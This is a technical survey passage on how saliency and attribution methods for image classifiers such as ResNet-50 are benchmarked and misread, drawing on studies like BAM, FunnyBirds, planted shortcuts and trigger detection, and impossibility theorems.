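Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a test called BAM by pasting objects, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten objects appears in each of ten scenes. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes in the same images. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is no better than guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The pasted objects therefore matter far more to the object network than to the scene network, although their exact importance to either is unknown.

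Yang and Kim turned this into three scores:

| Score | What a good map should do | Which saliency methods did well |
|---|---|---|
| Model contrast | Give the object more attribution for the object network than for the scene network | Grad-CAM |
| Input dependence | For the scene network, give a region less attribution when an object covers it | Grad-CAM, plain gradient |
| Input independence | Hardly change when a dog-like pattern appears that leaves the logits almost the same | Grad-CAM, plain gradient |

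Random regions would pass the input dependence test about half the time. In the input independence test, most of the other methods gave the dog-like pattern much more attribution in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim suggest that multiplying by the input, as Integrated Gradients does, is part of the reason.

The plain gradient did badly on model contrast because its maps differed little between the two networks. A method can avoid false alarms about the dog by never marking dogs strongly, so the contrast score is also needed.

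In a finer version, dogs appeared in only some of the scenes. When they appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them cut accuracy on that scene from 97% to 78%. When they appeared in all ten scenes, removing them cut it only from 95% to 93%. Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM followed these differences most closely.

Zhou and colleagues object that a scene network could ignore an informative object and rely on the background. The drop of 19 percentage points shows that this network did use the dog. But it still recognised 78% of the bamboo forests without a dog, so a faithful map does not have to highlight the dog in every photograph.

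### Cells that cannot affect the score

Rao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and a VGG network on grids of four ImageNet photographs. The network classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. They explained the logit for one photograph's class and measured what share of the positive attribution fell in that photograph's cell. A map that spread attribution evenly over the grid would score 25%.

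In an ordinary grid, the correct map isn't always clear. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the features of one dog can raise the logit for the other's breed, so a map that marks both may be correct. Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by running each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own final classifier, so that the top-left logit depends only on the top-left photograph. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell, where any attribution for the top-left logit would be wrong.

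Grad-CAM marked both cells because it averages a channel's gradient over all positions. Suppose the logit is twice the channel's activation in the top-left cell, and the activation is 3 in both the top-left and bottom-right cells. The gradients in the four cells are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives both cells 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 6 for the top-left cell and 0 for the bottom-right.

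This error does not arise when Grad-CAM is used in the usual way, on the last layer of an ordinary ResNet. The gradient there is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. Two zebras in one photograph would both contribute to the logit, so marking both would be correct. The error can still occur at earlier layers and in networks that end differently.

Gradient-based methods passed the test almost perfectly, which was nearly guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. On the ordinary grid, their pixel maps did badly, with positive attribution nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. RISE did poorly on both versions because its random masks often cover parts of several cells at once.

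Grad-CAM located the right cell well on the ordinary grid, but it usually explains only the last step of the network. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied them to the same final layer. This is expected for a ResNet, because gradient times input at that layer differs from the class activation map only in scale.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extends the comparison to seven networks, including ResNet-152. Integrated Gradients improved steadily as it was applied at later layers, from the pixels to the final layer, while Grad-CAM did poorly except near the end of the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the z⁺ rule located the right cell well at every depth, but other LRP rules could give considerably different results.

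That success is compatible with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that maps made with the z⁺ rule barely depend on the relevance at the top of the network. A convolution passes relevance only to nearby positions, so relevance that starts in the correct cell can stay near it even if the pattern inside the cell no longer depends on the class. The grid test cannot detect this loss of class dependence because it doesn't judge where attribution falls within a cell.

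### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) wanted to measure the importance of individual parts without creating off-distribution images. For *FunnyBirds*, they rendered 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The training images included birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts allowed, so removing a beak produces a kind of image the network has already seen. The ResNet-50 classified essentially all of the 500 complete test birds correctly.

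The known quantity is how much the logit falls when each part disappears. Correctness compares the order of these five effects with the order of the map's scores, using the average rank correlation ρ:

correctness = (1 + ρ) / 2

A value of 0.5 means no relationship. Completeness combines several checks on whether the map marks the parts the network needs and leaves out the others. Contrastivity compares maps for two wrong species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird. Each map should favour the parts that belong to its own species, and random maps would do so about half the time. These are the results for ResNet-50:

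| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Integrated Gradients did best overall, but its correctness of 0.59 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. Its 0.04 lead over Grad-CAM in correctness is also uncertain, because testing the same network on a larger set of birds changed the Integrated Gradients score by 0.03. The maps often identified relevant parts but gave little information about which mattered more.

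Hesse and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods may be bad at ranking parts, or a single score per part may be too simple to describe the network. The second is plausible because if either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing one barely changes the logit, as with the two zebras under occlusion. The "true" ranking, which comes from removing parts one at a time, may then depend on small differences. Summing attribution over each part may also contribute, because a blurred map gives a large wing a higher total than a small eye.

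Grad-CAM ranked first in BAM but well behind Integrated Gradients here. The pasted objects in BAM were a third to a half the size of the scene image, while many of the bird parts are small compared with a cell in Grad-CAM's grid. This difference in size probably explains part of the reversal, though the two tests also use different scores.

### A region that holds the only clue

Zhou and colleagues made one region of a photograph the only clue to its label. They collected photographs of similar bird species and randomly gave each photograph one of two labels, so the birds were useless for predicting the label. They then changed part of every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or altering the brightness. A network that ignored the change could be right only 50% of the time on average.

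Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34s this way, and 70 were more than 95% accurate. These 70 must have used the change, so about 100% of the attribution was expected to fall in the region where it could occur. SHAP did best of the five methods, placing an average of 69% of its attribution there, although the region covered 40% of the image. The other methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides groups of pixels and fits a simple model to the results.

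A network can correctly give a negative label because the top edge has no watermark. A faithful map should then mark the empty edge, so the expected region includes the place where a watermark would have been. The methods were often worse at marking this empty edge than at marking a watermark that was present. A method such as LIME, which hides parts of the image, can easily remove a watermark but can't add one by hiding an empty edge.

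The 100% target may be too strict for some of the changes. A network might recognise an unusually bright region by comparing it with the rest of the photograph, for example by subtracting the average brightness outside the region from the average inside. The outside pixels would then affect the logit even though they carry no information about the label, and a map that marked them would be correct. This objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise without such a comparison.

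As training made the networks more accurate, they had to rely more on the change, but for most methods the attribution in the changed region didn't rise consistently. SHAP on watermarks was the clearest exception, but it worked better on more visible watermarks, and people need the most help with causes that are hard to see.

### Shortcuts the user does not know about

In all these tests, the experimenter knows where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the user doesn't. They trained ResNet-50s and a small network on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they gave one class a shortcut: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

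They first confirmed that the networks used the shortcut by adding it to images each network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the shortcut's class. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and class.

When the researchers knew the shortcut and the image contained it, saliency maps could reveal a tag or stripes, but they were less effective at revealing blur. The maps also marked a shortcut for a normal network that didn't rely on it.

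To simulate an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues used images without it and compared the maps from normal networks with those from networks that had learned the shortcut. The maps did not differ clearly enough to reveal it. They may still have been faithful, because a network that uses a hospital tag when one is present may classify an untagged X-ray much as a normal network does, and faithful maps for that X-ray should then look similar. The limitation comes from explaining one image at a time, since a map can only highlight what is in that image.

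*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some kinds may be effective. But a measurable difference between two networks' maps would be of limited help to someone who has no clean copy of their network to compare it with.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in a ResNet-50, each of which made the network give a particular wrong label. They then ran 16 saliency methods on images containing a trigger and compared each map with the area the trigger covered. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. The comparison is slightly harsh, because the network may respond to only part of a trigger, and a faithful map would then leave the rest blank. But the test also favoured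 the methods by supplying images with the trigger, which a real user might not have.

Methods that generate images, including feature visualisation, don't need such an image. Casper and colleagues found that these methods were better at revealing triggers, though with much room for improvement. A generated image may therefore suggest a cause that nobody thought to look for, which researchers can then test on photographs.

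### Does success carry over to natural causes?

Yang and Kim regard their test as an easier version of the real problem, so a method that fails it will probably fail on natural photographs too, though passing does not guarantee success on them. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, because planted causes are usually strong and confined to one place. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers particularly strongly. A natural cause may be faint or spread over the image, and it usually acts together with other causes.

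Failures don't always carry over either, as Grad-CAM on the disconnected grid shows. The better method can also depend on the network. On the same artificial birds, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients had average scores of 0.86 and 0.85 for VGG16, but 0.69 and 0.81 for ResNet-50, so a developer who used the VGG16 results to choose between them for a ResNet-50 would have picked the lower-scoring method.

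Making the test more natural also makes the right answer less certain. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels that agreed with the bird species 80% of the time. The original features alone now allow 80% accuracy, and the planted change alone allows 100%. They divided the credit using Shapley values, which average what each source adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

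planted change: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

original features: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

The planted change gets 0.35/0.5 = 70% of the credit if the network makes full use of the birds and 100% if it ignores them, so any share between 70% and 100% is defensible. When the labels were random, the only correct share was about 100%.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it to explain the real network. The developer trains a similar network that must use a known feature, then checks whether the method finds it. This test is most informative if the known feature resembles the suspected one in size, visibility and position, because a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a slight change in colour.

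### What people do with the maps

Even when a map finds the cause, a person still has to interpret it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the importance of named concepts, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

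None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect that a classifier relied on a shortcut. The informed group, who knew what to look for, showed evidence of a benefit only from the concept explanations, and only for visible shortcuts. SmoothGrad didn't help them, although saliency maps could reveal a known, visible shortcut in the automatic comparison. That comparison used the exact position of the shortcut, whereas participants had to recognise it in a noisy map and decide how much it mattered.

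Saliency maps helped people in the husky and wolf task that Fel and colleagues used to test CRAFT. People who saw maps from the best saliency method were about 21 percentage points more accurate at predicting the classifier's output than people who saw no explanations.

Maps may have helped there because of the kind of cause involved. In a well-known earlier case described by Adebayo and colleagues, LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The snow and the animal are in different parts of the image, so marking the snow is enough to reveal the problem. If a classifier instead tells two species of fox apart by the colour of their ears, a faithful map marks the ears but doesn't show that the classifier is using their colour.

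Studies also need to compare saliency maps with other kinds of help, not only with no help. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that saliency maps were no more effective for users than the most similar training images. Such images are easy to find and don't directly show which pixels the network used. If they help as much as a map does, the map's benefit in a study isn't good evidence that its information about the network was useful.

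People's opinions of saliency maps are weaker evidence than how well they predict the network's behaviour. Poolpol and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful and the maps did well on automatic measures, but they warn that clinicians mainly want to know whether a map matches plausible signs of disease. A map that matches such signs may reassure a doctor even when the network relied on something else.

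Whether a map is faithful and whether it helps are therefore separate questions, and an average accuracy can hide the harm done by a persuasive map. Suppose a network labels 100 photographs and gets 80 right, and people must accept or reject each label:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
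| Wrong labels accepted | 10 | 16 |

In this invented example, the maps leave people's overall accuracy unchanged but make them more trusting, so they accept 16 wrong labels instead of 10. This could happen even if every map were faithful. If the network uses the animal's flank both when it correctly labels a zebra and when it labels a horse in a striped blanket "zebra", both maps mark the flank, and the viewer gets no reason to reject the wrong label.

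## What mistakes do people make when they read a saliency map?

A faithful map of the horse in the striped blanket marks the flank but doesn't show what the network found there. The viewer has to guess, and will usually guess whatever a person would have looked for. Many errors in reading saliency maps come from drawing conclusions that depend on information the map doesn't contain, even if the map is correct.

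### Reading "where" as "what"

A bright patch over a cat doesn't show whether the network used the cat's outline or its fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated these two cues by making images in which they conflict. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the texture of another, to produce pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 categories.

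Saliency maps could cover exactly the same cat for a network that relies mostly on texture and one that relies mostly on shape. A standard ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. On images like this, among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time and people chose it 95.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. That network chose the shape 81% of the time.

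These percentages show which property the network favours when the two conflict, but not how much it needs each one in an ordinary photograph, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They also object that style transfer fills the background with texture, and that the texture carries colours and pieces of outline with it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports the objection about the background. After the researchers turned the background white, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as they gradually restored the background.

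Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. Here is the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| Change to the photograph | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle a 3×3 grid of tiles (global shape) | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Shuffle a 6×6 grid of tiles (local shape) | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
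| Smooth surfaces but keep edges (texture) | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Remove colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

They conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But shuffling 36 tiles also creates false edges, and the smoothing leaves some texture, so one change may do more damage than the other.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare changes that do equal damage. They used hand-designed image features to measure J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and defined the damage as

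1 − J_changed / J_clean

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending the image along a grid. They conclude that texture matters more than shape.

The result may have reversed because of the new image changes rather than the matching. Jiang and colleagues also replaced edge-preserving smoothing with blur, and shuffling with bending. At one setting of each, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept less of its accuracy under blur (64.1%) than under bending (72.3%). Blur also softens outlines, so it doesn't test texture alone.

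Direct experiments therefore still give conflicting results on whether ResNet-50 depends more on shape or texture, and a saliency map doesn't separate the two. One can test what mattered in a particular photograph by changing one property inside the highlighted area. For the cat, one could smooth the fur while keeping the outline, then bend the outline while keeping the fur, and compare the changes in the logit.

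### Reading importance as a prediction

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a positive score does not imply that strengthening the feature would raise the logit, and a score of zero does not imply that changing the feature would do nothing. Complete, as before, means that the scores add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

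When there is only one feature, completeness means that its score must equal this whole difference. Here are four invented networks whose logit depends only on the brightness of one region. The baseline is black (0), and the region's brightness in the photograph is 0.5.

| Network | Logit at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
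| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The region scores 1 in networks A, B and C, but slightly brightening it raises the logit in A, lowers it in B and leaves it unchanged in C. In network D the region scores 0, yet brightening it raises the logit.

The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose someone wants to know which of two behaviours a network shows when one feature changes by up to δ, for example whether the logit rises or falls. They may use any rule that relies only on the feature's scores. Let the specificity be the rule's guaranteed chance of being right when the logit rises, and the sensitivity its guaranteed chance when the logit falls. Then

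specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss reaches 1, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing. The proof constructs a network with any chosen behaviour near the photograph and any chosen score, by changing the network's function farther from the photograph.

The theorem requires the baseline to extend beyond the range of changes in question, which a black image normally does. It also requires the possible networks to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. Like the theorem about generated images, this one concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often training produces misleading networks.

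Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained convolutional networks on three collections of small images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing, but so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. A single pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier, so a test that changed whole regions would be more relevant to how people use these maps.

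The scores can still predict changes in the output exactly if the output is linear in the features. This is true of the last step of a ResNet, which the class activation map (CAM) describes, but the scores don't exactly predict the effect of changing the pixels beneath a cell. The gradient is also reliable for a small enough change.

To see the effect of larger changes, one can run the network again on altered images. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, provided its output cannot change too steeply. Those runs check a whole range of possible values for the pixels. Testing only whether removing the watermark changes the label takes one run, though the filled-in area may also affect the result.

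### Forgetting the settings

Suppose a logit is 3(1 − x), where x is the brightness of a region, so darkness counts as evidence for the class. If a black cat fills the region, x = 0. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the region a score of 0, as it did for the zebra's black stripes, but a mid-grey baseline gives 1.5 and a white one gives 3. Each score is correct for its baseline, but a viewer who doesn't know the baseline was black will conclude that the network ignored the cat.

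*Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises against a baseline of zeros for images and recommends a blurred or average image. A blurred baseline can also miss regions, such as a patch of plain sky, which scores almost nothing because it looks the same after blurring. The same survey argues that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the map as the only correct one. Comparing maps from a black baseline and a white one is an easy way to see which conclusions depend on the choice.

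Many programs display absolute values, so a region that contributes −4 to the zebra logit looks as bright as one that contributes +4. A viewer may then mistake evidence against "zebra" for evidence for it. Grad-CAM instead leaves out negative evidence. A map with one colour for positive scores, another for negative scores and a neutral colour for zero avoids both errors. This helps only if the signs are reliable, and SmoothGrad's signs were not reliable in Murphy and Shrestha's tests.

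The colour scale can also mislead. Software usually stretches each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. A map that peaks at 0.05 then looks as strong as one that peaks at 5, and a photograph in which no region matters much still gets a vivid hot spot. Stretching can also move zero, so that if the scores run from −1 to 3 and the program maps them onto 0 to 1, a pixel with no effect ends up at 0.25 and looks mildly important. Maps that people will compare should share one scale, with the numbers printed beside it.

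Finally, the map depends on which output it explains. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, even if that amount depends on the photograph. For logits z and any function g of the pixels x,

exp(z_c + g(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g(x)) = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2021 that the gradient of a logit can change arbitrarily while the network's probabilities stay the same. If the same function g of the input is added to every logit, the softmax output doesn't change, but the gradient of every logit gains the gradient of g.

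This is easy to do in a ResNet. If a channel in the last stage responds to grass, adding 5 to its weight for all 1,000 classes leaves every probability unchanged but makes the CAM for every class highlight any grass in the image. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to shrink such shared components, so the effect is probably smaller in trained ResNets than it could be in principle. Explaining the difference between two logits, or the log-probability of a class, removes the problem because g cancels out.

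### Ignoring instability

A map describes one photograph, and a nearly identical photograph may have a very different map. Ghorbani and colleagues reported in 2019 that changes to a photograph that are too small to see can drastically alter its map without changing the predicted class. Kindermans and colleagues had shown in 2017 that some maps change when one adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the first layer to keep the network's outputs the same.

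Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested more ordinary changes: a 15-degree rotation, a shift of 20 pixels, extra brightness, noise and JPEG compression. They compared two maps only if the network predicted the same class for both images, because a map should be free to change when the prediction does. These are the ImageNet results, averaged over ResNet-50 and three other networks:

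| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the 100 highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

GradientSHAP is related to Integrated Gradients and uses random sampling. The paper gives rank correlations on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship, which makes them look higher. The table converts them to the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship. An overlap of 0.06 means only about 11 of the 100 highest values are in the same places.

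Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every network and dataset. Its coarse grid explains much of this, since a shift of 20 pixels is less than the width of one cell. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also don't describe realigning the maps after a shift or rotation. Without this step, the comparison counts a map as unstable even when it correctly follows a zebra that has moved to the right.

The paper reports that, on average, 63.3% of the altered ImageNet photographs kept their predicted class, but the highest rates it lists for each of the five changes, across all settings, average only 40.8%. These figures cannot both be right, so it is unclear how many pairs of images some of the results are based on. Keeping the same class is also a loose requirement, because a photograph whose zebra probability drops from 0.95 to 0.40 can still meet it.

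An unstable map may be faithful. Suppose a photograph shows two zebras, x₁ and x₂ measure the evidence from each, and the logit equals the larger of the two values. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1). The logit is 1.00 both times, but the gradient map jumps from one zebra to the other, and both maps are correct. Any ReLU network can behave like this, because its gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the border between pieces.

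Stability doesn't show that a map is faithful either. A program that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable, and an edge detector is fairly stable too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar make the same point about their own measure.

LIME relies on random sampling, so it can give different maps for the same photograph and network. More samples should reduce this sampling error. If the photograph changed slightly between two maps, the difference may reflect a real change in the network's behaviour. Covering the disputed region in both versions and comparing the changes in the logit can test this. In either case, a single map is not enough to support a conclusion such as "the network ignored the zebra on the right". Making maps for several slightly altered copies of the photograph, then realigning them, shows which highlighted regions recur.

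### Choosing the map that fits one's guess

Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction. In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they encountered this problem in their daily work. Someone who already favours one explanation can then choose the map that supports it, perhaps without noticing.

A striking example in a paper or a presentation is weak evidence unless the reader knows how many maps the researchers looked at. Suppose each of ten methods has a one in five chance of producing a map that fits a particular guess, whether or not the guess is right. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one map fits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Choosing among photographs, layers and baselines raises the probability further.

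Average test scores don't always show which map to believe. Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had the same deletion score on breast scans with attention masking, but their maps for a scan without a lesion looked noticeably different. If two conflicting maps are meant to measure the same thing, at most one can be right, but these two methods may measure different things.

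*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes checking that two saliency maps are comparable before treating a difference between them as a real disagreement. Both methods should explain the same output at the same level of detail (such as pixels or regions), use the same baseline, and treat missing features in the same way. One should then recompute each map with more samples or steps to rule out numerical error. A plain gradient map and a SHAP map fail these checks because only SHAP uses a baseline.

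Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanation is right either. The survey cites Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a reason why methods must disagree, but in the networks constructed for the proof, every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same uninformative score. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations a goal of training. Agreement produced this way may be convenient, but it adds little evidence that the shared explanation is right.

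The best protection is to choose the method and settings, and pick the photographs at random, before looking at any maps. If two maps still disagree about a region, changing that region and running the network again is more informative than adding a third map.

### What to report beside a map

- The network and its exact weights, the method, and the layer.
- The output explained, such as a logit, a log-probability or the difference between two logits, with its value for this photograph.
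- The baseline, or whatever replaced the hidden pixels.
- The treatment of negative scores, any smoothing, and a colour scale with numbers.
- How much the map varies between repeated runs and between slightly altered copies of the photograph.
- How the researchers chose the photograph, and which other methods and settings they tried.
- The change in the output when one alters the highlighted region, and what exactly one altered.
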